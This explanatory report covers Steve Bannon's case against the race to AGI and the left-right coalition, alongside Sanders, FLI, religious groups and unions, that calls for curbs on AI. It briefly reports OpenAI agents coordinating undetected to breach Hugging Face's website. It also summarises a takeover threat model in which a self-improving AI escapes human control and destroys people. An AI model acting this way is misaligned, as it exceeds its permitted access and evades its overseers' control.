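# Steve Bannon and the left-right coalition against AGI and Big Tech

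## What does Steve Bannon say is wrong with the race to AGI?

Steve Bannon is an American political strategist and broadcaster, and one of the most influential voices in the movement behind President Donald Trump. A former naval officer and investment banker, he chaired the right-wing news site Breitbart, advised Trump's 2016 campaign and became White House chief strategist. Trump fired him in 2017, partly because he was outspoken, according to Fortune (2025). Since 2019 he has hosted *War Room*, a daily programme for Trump's activists, and he now campaigns on the show and elsewhere against the way American companies are developing artificial intelligence. As part of that campaign, he shared a Washington stage with Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, in September 2026. The next morning NPR broadcast Inskeep's interview with him, *Steve Bannon shares why he think AI development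 needs to be slowed down* (2026), about why he wants the industry reined in. Bannon still supports Trump and wants him to be the one who acts, so the headline of Spokane Public Radio's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026) slightly overstates the break.

The companies Bannon attacks are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The step after that is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. AI safety advocates, the researchers and campaigners trying to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control, have warned about both for years. Bannon, by contrast, is a leader of the MAGA populists (after Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again"), the Trump supporters who put workers, borders and national sovereignty ahead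 of business interests. They were opposed to Big Tech, the largest technology companies, including the leading AI developers, before they took an interest in AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, told Nguyen of The Verge that their quarrel with the industry dates back to a belief that it was silencing conservatives (*MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*).

In May 2025 Bannon said on *War Room* that AI "may have tremendous upside for man", and he repeated the concession that September in his closing remarks at the National Conservatism Conference (NatCon), an annual gathering of the intellectual right. "But you're looking into a bottomless pit," he added. He objects that the country is building AI before thinking it through. His objection combines four distinct arguments, and his allies do not all accept the same ones.

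### Jobs

Bannon's argument about work took shape in May 2025, after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. On *War Room* on 28 May, Bannon said that without action the country would have "mass unemployment, particularly among entry-level people under 30" (Axios, *MAGA's AI juggling act*, 2025). He was more specific by January 2026, when he told Mitchell in *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (2026) that people get into a profession in their twenties, and that AI was blocking the way in administrative, managerial and junior technical work. He also thought this explained much of Trump's fall in approval among the youngest voters. Mitchell put that fall at 42 points in a year, but approval ratings alone can't establish that AI caused it.

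AlterNet's *Trump's former chief strategist now warns his agenda will 'crush the working class'* quotes Bannon, from a November 2025 ABC News report, as saying that AI could "crush the working class". But the jobs he names are mostly office jobs. Charlie Kirk, another prominent MAGA activist, heard the same warning from Amodei and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He thought that people who work with their hands would probably be spared, and that the first victims would be college-educated professionals who increasingly vote Democratic. Bannon's claim about the working class depends on a further assumption, such as that capable robots will arrive soon after capable software.

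The forecasts also come largely from companies with something to sell. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Salon in 2025 that many of the industry's warnings amount to marketing, since talk of superintelligence helps firms raise money. Jon Stokes, who co-founded an AI company and interviewed Bannon in December 2025 for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, shares this suspicion and doubts that AI will take all the jobs within three to five years. But he reports that his own firm no longer hires junior programmers, because AI tools do their work. That evidence supports Bannon's narrow claim, about people starting office careers, better than his broad one about the working class.

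The left shares almost all of this argument. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* described Bannon, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson and progressive politicians as all saying that Californian oligarchs have released a product that will take Americans' jobs and harm their children. Unemployment matters less to AI safety advocates, who focus on catastrophe.

### "Crony capitalism"

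Bannon's second objection is to what the government does for AI companies. "I'm a capitalist," he said on *War Room* in November 2025. "This is not capitalism. This is corporatism and crony capitalism." Will Steakin reported the remark that month as part of a wider revolt in ABC News' *Inside MAGA's growing fight to stop Trump's AI revolution* (2025). The article grouped Bannon with Carlson and the activist Laura Loomer as people who thought Trump's support for AI would make Republicans lose the 2026 election.

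The administration has done the industry real favours. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that by December 2025 it had rolled back regulations, awarded large contracts, partly shielded technology companies from tariffs and helped to broker AI deals in the Middle East. It was also trying to stop states from regulating the industry. Bannon's favourite illustration is that opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill involves more restrictions than building what he calls the most dangerous technology in history (quoted in Raw Story's *'Dangerous': Steve Bannon leads MAGA civil war on Trump's AI policy*). The White House would answer that light regulation is how America will beat China and create new jobs. Whether one calls the policy cronyism depends largely on whether one believes this argument.

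Bannon made his clearest claim about alliances in the December interview with Axios, saying that Americans in general detest the "broligarchs", his word for the technology billionaires, and that "they actually unite the populist left and right". He predicted that the same men would abandon Trump as soon as the midterm campaign turned ugly. Polling partly supports the claim about unity. In a Pew Research survey that Salon cited in 2025, 64% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans worried that AI regulation would not go far enough. This shows support for regulation in both parties, but not that either party detests the billionaires.

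Bannon openly draws on a theory from the left. In October 2025, in Becker's interview *Steve Bannon*, he called MAGA "neo-Brandeisians", after Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who saw concentrated economic power as a danger to democracy. The best-known neo-Brandeisian of recent years is Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Bannon said with evident pleasure that technology executives use her name as a curse. He wants the big firms broken up, and he argued that American elites have copied the Chinese Communist Party's model of fusing private power with state power. Sharing a theory has not made the left and right dependable partners, however. A month later, Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance* (2025) used Khan and Bannon as its example of that alliance crumbling.

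Becker asked Bannon what would happen to ordinary voters' retirement savings if the government broke up the handful of technology companies whose stocks hold up the market. Bannon answered that many smaller, more enterprising firms would be worth more than the giants they replaced, but he gave no figures. He added that part of the rise in the share prices of companies such as Nvidia, which makes AI chips, was "AI fantasy", a bubble as bad as the one in internet shares in the 1990s. This is compatible with his belief that AI is the greatest transformation in human history, since the internet did change the economy after its early investors had lost their money.

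### Who decides

"I don't want them making decisions for the American people," Bannon told the NatCon audience about Silicon Valley's AI developers, to loud applause. He returns to this argument more often than to any of his other three. In October 2025 he complained to Becker that three or four companies were driving towards AGI "with no controls at all". On *War Room* on 6 November, as transcribed in Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as "boy geniuses"*, he called their leaders incompetent at everything outside a narrow area of technology. By December he had reduced the argument, for Stokes, to a question about self-government: "Who decides what direction we go?"

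This argument doesn't depend on any forecast. Even if AGI turned out to be safe and made everyone richer, a few executives would still have made the decision for the whole country without asking the public. Bannon also thinks the usual check has failed, because the White House technology office is, as he told Mitchell, "basically captive" to the industry. Mitchell reports that Sriram Krishnan, a senior AI adviser there, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backed a $100 million political fund opposed to strict AI safeguards. These ties give Bannon's claim some support, but they don't show that the industry controls the office.

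Bannon's objection to concentrated power is the one others share most. He said in September 2026 that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", as reported in Curi's *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026). Sanders, in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), objected to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". The Future of Life Institute, the AI safety nonprofit that organised the event where both men spoke, also campaigns against concentrations of power.

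But Bannon mixes the principle with contempt for the people concerned. In the same remarks at NatCon, he called them "folks on the spectrum", a jibe about autism, and doubted their dedication to the United States. It is hard to tell from such remarks how much he would object if people he considered patriots held the same unaccountable power.

### Loss of control

Bannon's fourth argument is that people could lose control of the technology itself. In May 2025 he wanted AI "reviewed, thought through" before that could happen. By December he was emphasizing irreversibility, telling Stokes that some mistakes can be undone but "You can't unwind this." This is a respectable case for caution even if disaster is not likely, because if an error would be permanent, the checking has to come first. Bannon also told Stokes that "we are summoning the demon", an image that Elon Musk, whom he loathes, used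 in 2014.

Stokes thinks Bannon is describing the danger that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AGI could improve its own code and training, and that each improvement would make it better at the next, until it was far more intelligent than any human. It would then have no need of people and would probably destroy them as a side effect of pursuing some goal of its own. Stokes does not believe in superintelligence and compares this kind of talk to campfire ghost stories.

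Bannon shares this conclusion but relies little on the reasoning behind it. At NatCon he called the downside something that "nobody understands and nobody can articulate", although Yudkowsky had published a well-known paper on the danger in 2008. Bannon also uses the word "control" more loosely than AI safety researchers do. They usually mean that developers may lose control of the machine, while he often means that the public has lost control of the developers. When he told Becker that AI was "literally out of control", for example, his next sentence was about companies without guardrails. The two worries can support the same restrictions, but a well-regulated company could still lose control of its AI.

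This is the argument for which Bannon draws most on AI safety advocates, and it divides the left. Sanders has sided with those who fear a literal catastrophe, while other critics of the industry regard such fears as more hype and would rather talk about the harm AI does to people now. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Bannon was still speaking of a "bottomless pit" in September 2026, as researchers in Silicon Valley warned that advanced systems were becoming more likely to escape human control.

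### Nation and faith

Two further convictions run through all of this, and neither came from Sanders or from AI safety research.

One of Bannon's objections is nationalist. He told Becker that technology leaders "do not believe in the nation-state", and he traced the conflict to one week in January 2017. Xi Jinping, China's leader, spoke at Davos, and Bannon heard him describe a world of trading networks centred on China in which nations fade away. Days later, Trump put the nation first in an inaugural address that Bannon helped to write. Bannon places Silicon Valley on Xi's side because he thinks it also prefers networks to countries. So when executives say that America must race to beat China, he does not trust that they are loyal to America. His long feud with Musk also stems from his nationalism. The two clashed over H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers, and Salon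 raised the possibility that AI is just another part of their struggle for influence over Trump.

The other conviction is religious. Bannon thinks AI leaders want transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. "All of them focus on one thing: eternal life," he told Becker. He expects AI, robotics, quantum computing, advanced chips and biotechnology to combine to produce enhanced humans. Parents would then enhance their children to get them into Harvard, and families who refused because they believe God made them in his image would fall behind. A secular reader can share the worry that competition would pressure families into enhancement, but Bannon's main objection is that the project mocks God, which no safety test would resolve.

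Josh Hawley, the Republican senator from Missouri, shares this view. He devoted his own speech at the same conference to the threat of transhumanism, which he said "rejects the common man's worth" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *ICYMI*, 2025).

Joe Allen covers AI and transhumanism for Bannon's *War Room* and wrote *Dark Aeon*, a book about both. In 2025 Bannon described Musk, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as horsemen of the apocalypse. Allen told Salon that this was a figure of speech, but that when Bannon calls transhumanism blasphemy against the Holy Spirit, he means it far more literally than Allen himself would.

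Allen is the more cautious of the two about jobs as well. In January 2026 he thought AI could not yet replace American workers, but that job losses would be drastic if its abilities kept growing. He wanted states to obstruct the companies in the meantime, though he expected the public's willingness to tolerate the technology to matter more than any law. He also told Mitchell that the issue might produce odd partnerships, such as one between Bernie Sanders and Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida.

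## How did Bannon come to share a platform with progressives and AI safety advocates?

Allen's guess was close. Eight months later Sanders was in unlikely company over AI, but with Bannon rather than DeSantis. Sanders and Bannon had no history of working together. In November 2016 Sanders called on Trump to rescind Bannon's appointment as chief strategist, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders Calls on Donald Trump to Rescind Stephen Bannon's Position* (2016).

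A fight in Congress, a one-sentence statement and a long declaration preceded the September 2026 conference. They gave rise to what the press calls a coalition, a loose set of people and groups from left and right who back limits on advanced AI. It has no membership and no shared programme.

### The fight over state AI laws

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans added a clause to Trump's large tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Overriding state law this way is called federal preemption. Congress often sets a national standard when it preempts state law, but this clause included none, so AI companies would have faced few rules written specifically for AI for a decade.

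Supporters argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American firms in the race with China. The House passed the bill by a single vote in May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican and at the time a close ally of Trump, voted for it and then said she hadn't known the clause was there. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, because the special budget procedure Republicans were using allows only provisions that affect spending or revenue.

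Opposition to the ban was already broad. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it, as did 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Senate Democrats such as Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey fought it alongside unions and child safety groups. AI safety advocates wanted to keep the state laws because Congress had passed almost none of its own, and even Amodei opposed a ten-year ban. On the right, Hawley opposed the ban in the Senate, while Bannon used *War Room* to rally Trump's activists against it.

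Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, first negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws like her state's, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the clause. On 1 July 2025 the Senate agreed by 99 to 1, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against.

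That margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the ban. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, the ban was going to fail, and its supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. Cruz himself voted to remove it. The governors' letter is better evidence that the right was divided, since they wrote it while the outcome was still open. The alliance was also easy to form, because a senator who wanted strict national rules and a governor who simply disliked orders from Washington could oppose the same clause without agreeing on what any AI law should contain.

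In November 2025 House Republican leaders revived preemption by trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, with Trump's public support, but gave up after objections from both parties. On 11 December Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband funds from states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a national law that would override state ones, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so they stayed in force unless a court or Congress intervened. Bannon's side had defeated preemption twice in Congress but failed to persuade the White House he supports.

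### The superintelligence statement

The dispute over preemption was about who may regulate AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, as well as "strong public buy-in". FLI dates from 2014 and had early backing from Musk and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Bannon, Tech Icons Join Call to Halt Superintelligent AI Development*.

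Bannon signed the call for a superintelligence ban, as did Glenn Beck, the conservative broadcaster who founded Blaze Media, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the computer scientists whose research made modern AI possible. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists Prince Harry, the Pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and former national security officials Mike Mullen and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser.

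The two conditions help explain how such people could sign the same sentence. Hinton and Bengio have been asking for scientific consensus on safety, and Bannon demands public consent when he asks who decides. Because both conditions must hold, neither side gave anything up. Even someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could sign without conceding anything. But FLI didn't specify how to establish that scientists agreed or how much public support would count as strong, and these gaps would probably cause trouble for a real ban.

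No ban followed. Modern Diplomacy judged that the statement could have little practical effect without government backing, which seems right. But the statement gave Bannon a public link to AI safety researchers that went beyond quoting them on his show.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI's next project required more of its participants. They drafted *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) over several workshops and then met to ratify it, according to FLI's 4 March press release, Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026). FLI's copy of the declaration places the meeting in New Orleans on 26–28 January 2026. The Verge's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes how the text came out of this private gathering.

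The organisers deliberately left out industry leaders such as Altman and Musk and invited unions, religious groups and civil society organisations instead, according to Emilia Javorsky of FLI, as summarised in Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

Bannon signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its website displays his name at the top, between Bengio's and Rice's, and Hardin lists him among the endorsers as "Steve Bannon (The War Room)". The fourth name at the top is Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, so people from industry could sign the declaration even though they were excluded from drafting it. According to the site, 908 individuals and 313 organisations have signed, up from about 40 organisations at the launch.

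The text contains 33 principles under five headings. (Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives the number as 34.)

| Heading | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping Humans in Charge | 7 | An off-switch for powerful systems; no superintelligence until the two conditions of October 2025 hold |
| Avoiding Concentration of Power | 6 | No AI monopolies; no government bailouts for AI companies |
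| Protecting the Human Experience | 7 | Safety tests for chatbots before release; labels on realistic AI-generated content |
| Human Agency and Liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; no curtailing of speech or religious practice |
| Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies | 7 | Legal liability for defects; criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm |

The principles include something for almost everyone in the coalition. The ban on bailouts fits Bannon's complaint about crony capitalism, and the off-switch comes straight from AI safety research. The principles are vaguest where left and right disagree. They state that AI's benefits "should be shared broadly", but don't specify whether that means higher taxes, stronger unions or just cheaper goods. They don't mention China or data centres.

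Hardin lists the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the country's largest union federation, among the supporters, but the institute's backing was more reserved than a signature would be. In a separate statement on the declaration's own site, it supported "the spirit" of the principles and added eight demands of its own, starting with stronger labour rights and collective bargaining. It also warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable.

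The declaration binds nobody. FLI was already spending up to $8 million on an advertising campaign in five states, including Iowa, Kentucky and Maine. Days after the launch, it announced a partnership with DeSantis, who directed Florida's agencies to work with FLI on a form for reporting harm from AI companions and on training for crisis counsellors. The partnership is a small achievement, and it isn't clear that the declaration contributed to it, but it did get a Republican governor's administration working with AI safety advocates.

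### Why religious conservatives joined

Some religious conservatives joined because, like Bannon and Hawley, they object to transhumanism. In FLI's press release, Michael Toscano, who directs a technology programme at the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of pursuing "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". The declaration's preamble accommodates this view. It condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, and it names faith among the things at risk.

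Beck frames the matter as idolatry. When Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs FLI, appeared on his show, Beck told him that Altman "believes he's creating God", according to Blaze Media's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity* (2025). Tegmark argued that superintelligence would leave humanity in deep trouble. The two men support the same policy for largely unrelated reasons.

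The other reason is concern for children, which probably has wider appeal. The declaration opposes chatbots that exploit children's emotional attachment or encourage compulsive use, and it opposes letting AI replace families, friendships and faith communities. Supporting these principles doesn't require religious belief, and both the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders signed the declaration.

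Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders also endorsed the text. Their endorsements show that the coalition has reached the leadership of American evangelicalism, but they are weaker evidence of what ordinary evangelicals think.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

By the summer of 2026, the coalition's warnings had unexpected support from within the AI industry. On 29 July, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published an appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that they might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). Just before the Assembly, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay promising to rein in Anthropic's most advanced work.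 Shepard and Birnbaum report that he gave two main reasons: AI was getting better at improving itself, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had worked together, undetected, to breach the website of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the essay.

Trump called the fears "a hoax", while Bannon took the essay as a confession. In a statement to Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, he said the oligarchs had finally had to admit that "they've lied from the beginning" about the dangers. The vindication was awkward because the coalition's best evidence now came from the executives it trusts least.

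The Pro-Human Assembly took place on 15 September in a Washington hotel. FLI organised it, and several hundred people came, according to a New York Times estimate that Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*, passes on. That is a respectable crowd for a policy conference, though hardly a mass movement. The list of speakers was more impressive than the numbers. It included:

- politicians from both parties, among them Blackburn, who had killed the ban on state laws, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus;
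- Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, and other labour leaders;
- Walter Kim and Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco;
- Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over his fears about safety;
- Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot.

During a panel on children's safety, two parents described the harmful conversations their children had with chatbots before killing themselves. Garcia had told Curi beforehand that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good one on children's online safety. Her remark points to a way Congress could split the coalition, by offering parents the protections they want in a bill that also satisfies the industry.

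Sanders spoke in the afternoon, and Bannon spoke right after him. Both attacked the AI billionaires, but Sanders wanted action from Congress and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted an executive order and a complete technological break with China. Bannon said Sanders had done "a great job of summarizing the risk" and that both were trying to rise above partisanship.

The immediate effect in Congress was small. Stan reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, conceded that guardrails might be necessary but ruled out a moratorium, saying, "We will lose the race." Shepard and Birnbaum thought Congress had only a slim chance of passing anything before the end of the year.

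### Allies, or two speakers at one event?

Most of the coverage led with the pairing of Sanders and Bannon, and some of it promised more than the event delivered. The most enthusiastic language came from journalists writing before either man had spoken, when they had little more to go on than a list of speakers. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) announced that the two had "joined forces", and Curi's preview for Axios called them and Coxon "unlikely" allies. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026) also appeared a few hours before their speeches.

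Two of these outlets became more careful afterwards. NPR added to the summary of its later version, Javaid and Huo's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), that "their policy proposals are far apart". Curi, reporting from the event for Axios, wrote that it had shown "the limits of the new political convergence". The New York Times had been precise from the start. It wrote in its summary, which One News Page's *Sanders and Bannon call for AI curbs at pro-human summit* (2026) reproduces, that the men would "appear separately".

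Shepard and Birnbaum, writing for Bloomberg after the event, still called them "unlikely allies". They offered the best evidence for the term, Bannon's praise of Sanders, but they reported no joint proposal and they too described the disagreement about how to act. Janssen (2026) gave the most sober account in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*. Her New Republic article has "strange bedfellows" under the headline, but she wrote that the men simply "wound up at the same conference" and found it unclear how the enthusiasm would lead to action.

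Sanders and Bannon both had ties to FLI. Bannon had signed its statement and its declaration, and Sanders had invited Tegmark to a discussion on Capitol Hill that spring, according to the newsletter Pekingnology. But none of these six outlets reports an alliance between the two men in the ordinary sense, with a shared bill, a shared organisation or plans to work together again. There is a stronger case for calling the unions, evangelical organisations and safety advocates who agreed on a text in New Orleans an alliance, though they made fewer headlines.

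The label "Bernie-to-Bannon" had circulated for months before the Assembly. Lila Shroff used it in *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly*, published in The Atlantic on 13 May 2026. She called the coalition "emergent" and treated it as a sign of anxiety in both parties. Her evidence was that Sanders and Bannon had recently made similar attacks on "AI oligarchs", Sanders in writing and Bannon on a podcast. The phrase first described a range of opinion and only later came to sound like the name of a partnership.

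The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) also named Sanders and Bannon in June as the political extremes of a movement of parents, religious leaders, environmentalists and former Tea Party activists. Its examples include two Indiana farmers who campaigned to unseat three county officials over a data centre planned 300 yards from their home. People like them had never been politically active before, and their grievance didn't depend on what Sanders or Bannon thought.

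### How united are voters?

The best test of the headlines is a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran in late September 2026, shortly after the Assembly. It found that 64% of Americans, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, think AI is developing too fast, and only 8% think it is developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

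This is technically a majority of both parties, but the gap is 22 points. The margin of error was 2.9 points for the whole sample and must be wider for Republicans alone, so their majority is not secure. The Associated Press' own reporters, Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, wrote that "only about half" of Republicans shared the worry. (The second reporter is Linley Sanders, not the senator.)

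Republicans look more worried in other polls. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question around the end of May, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats said AI was advancing too quickly. Trump's attack on the industry's warnings in September may have moved some of his supporters since then. But the two pollsters also used different samples and wording, and younger people were more worried than older people in the AP-NORC poll but slightly less worried in YouGov's. These differences make it risky to infer a trend from the two polls.

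Agreement is much stronger on goals. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said so about protecting workers, with similar shares in each party. Sanders and Bannon both took these two causes to the Assembly. Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats cared more about environmental harm. A politician who wants to slow AI down will therefore find that many Republican voters agree until competition with China comes up.

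The Future of Life Institute's own figures are more favorable to its cause, and they deserve more caution. *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), its survey of 1,004 likely voters, found that 80% preferred humans in charge with strong oversight and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, which left little room for someone who wants both rapid progress and strong oversight.

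Voters also don't know whom to trust to oversee AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party on AI, and those who preferred one party split almost evenly. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters wanted AI developed carefully, but 28% would leave oversight to the industry, 26% to the states and 24% to Congress. Bannon wants the president to act, but only 11% chose the president.

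## Where do Bannon, Hawley and Sanders agree on AI and work, and where do they part?

Bannon, Hawley and Sanders all claim that AI will replace a great many workers while the few who own it keep the gains. At the Assembly, Bannon accused the AI chief executives of wanting to "socialize all the risk with the American people" and "keep all the upside", as Shepard and Birnbaum report. In December 2025, Sanders cited Bill Gates' prediction that humans "won't be needed for most things" and asked, "how do people get an income to feed their families?" (quoted in The Independent). Hawley cares about status as well as money. In his 2025 speech against transhumanism, he argued that the AI revolution, as its leaders are conducting it, works against the ordinary working man and in favour of a rich elite.

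### Where the job-loss figures come from

Sanders has used the most alarming number. In October 2025 his staff on the Senate's labour committee warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, or roughly three in every five. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) counts their report among the early steps of his campaign on AI. The staff produced the figure by having ChatGPT estimate how much of each occupation machines could take over, based on federal descriptions of the work. This is weak evidence for such a large claim, because the estimates leave out what the machines would cost, whether customers would accept them and what new jobs might appear. The Independent reported Sanders' argument alongside a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that put the share of replaceable jobs at a little over 11%.

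Sanders has since given vaguer figures. He spoke of "tens of millions of jobs" at the Assembly, according to Stan, and of "many millions" in the Senate in December.

Bannon took up Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs, and Hawley has repeated Amodei's warning, from the same interview, that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years. Sanders also cites Amodei, in a bill discussed below. Their agreement is therefore less impressive than it looks, because they are partly repeating one executive's guess.

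The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But their paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November report by Head Topics. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, was at least partly responsible.

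These studies fit a warning about young office workers better than one about 100 million jobs. They only measure what AI has done so far, so they can't refute a ten-year forecast, but they don't support the claim that mass unemployment has already begun.

### Hawley's bills

Hawley has mostly proposed to make companies disclose what they are doing and submit to tests, and he has found Democrats to join him.

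Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act with Mark Warner of Virginia in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. They would also have to report positions they had decided not to fill, which matters because companies can shrink their junior staff without firing anyone. The reports would help settle the argument over how many jobs are being lost to AI, though the bill wouldn't save any of those jobs. Its main weakness is that employers would judge for themselves whether AI was the cause. A company could blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or avoid bad publicity by blaming something else. Warner later included workers in a much wider AI programme, which he set out in a July speech published by his office as *On the Senate Floor,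 Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026).

Hawley wrote two other bills with Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut in the autumn of 2025:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Energy Department test the most advanced systems for dangers such as loss of control. Developers who released a system without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to draw up a plan for permanent oversight, and the text mentions nationalisation as something to consider.
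- The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, make chatbots disclose that they are not human, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from children or encourage them to kill themselves.

Congress had not enacted any of this by early September 2026, though bipartisan proposals on AI regulation had made progress, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Shepard and Birnbaum expected Congress to spend its short session after the election mainly on the Pentagon's budget.

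### Sanders' bills

In December 2025 Sanders called for a national halt to building data centres, probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to Davidson (2025) in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which followed in March, would stop anyone from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions. The government would have to approve AI products before their release. New data centres would have to create union jobs, and they could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or take subsidies. Local communities could reject them.

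The labour condition is the hardest to meet. Congress would have to adopt policies "to prevent job displacement" by AI and ensure that the companies share their wealth with the public. The bill doesn't specify how much displacement would be acceptable. If none is, the moratorium might never end, although Congress could pass a later law to lift it.

Much of the bill's case consists of quotations from AI executives and other billionaires. Sanders included Amodei's forecast, a prediction by Microsoft's Suleyman that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, and Musk's remark about "summoning the demon", which Bannon has also used. Quoting AI executives against their own industry is effective politics, but it means Sanders is relying on forecasts from people he otherwise accuses of misleading the public.

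Bannon has publicly backed the proposal, which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York sponsors in the House. This is the closest he and Sanders have come to a common policy. Sanders told the Journal that on this issue many right-wing people "have the same concerns that I have". But by September the bill had no Senate co-sponsors, and the 14 House members supporting it were all Democrats. It is unclear whether Bannon accepts the bill's conditions on climate and unions or just wants construction to stop.

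The second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, goes further. Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sanders' office, they argued that they were holding the companies to their own promises. OpenAI, for example, had said it would "halt further development" if its technology advanced beyond its ability to operate safely. Casar complained that advanced AI is less regulated than a food truck, much as Bannon complains that it is less regulated than a nail salon.

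The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves them.

Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that only matches people would normally count as AGI, not superintelligence. Read literally, the definition might cover some products already on sale, depending on what counts as a "broad range". The bill is also stricter than the statement Bannon signed in October 2025, which set conditions for lifting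 the ban.

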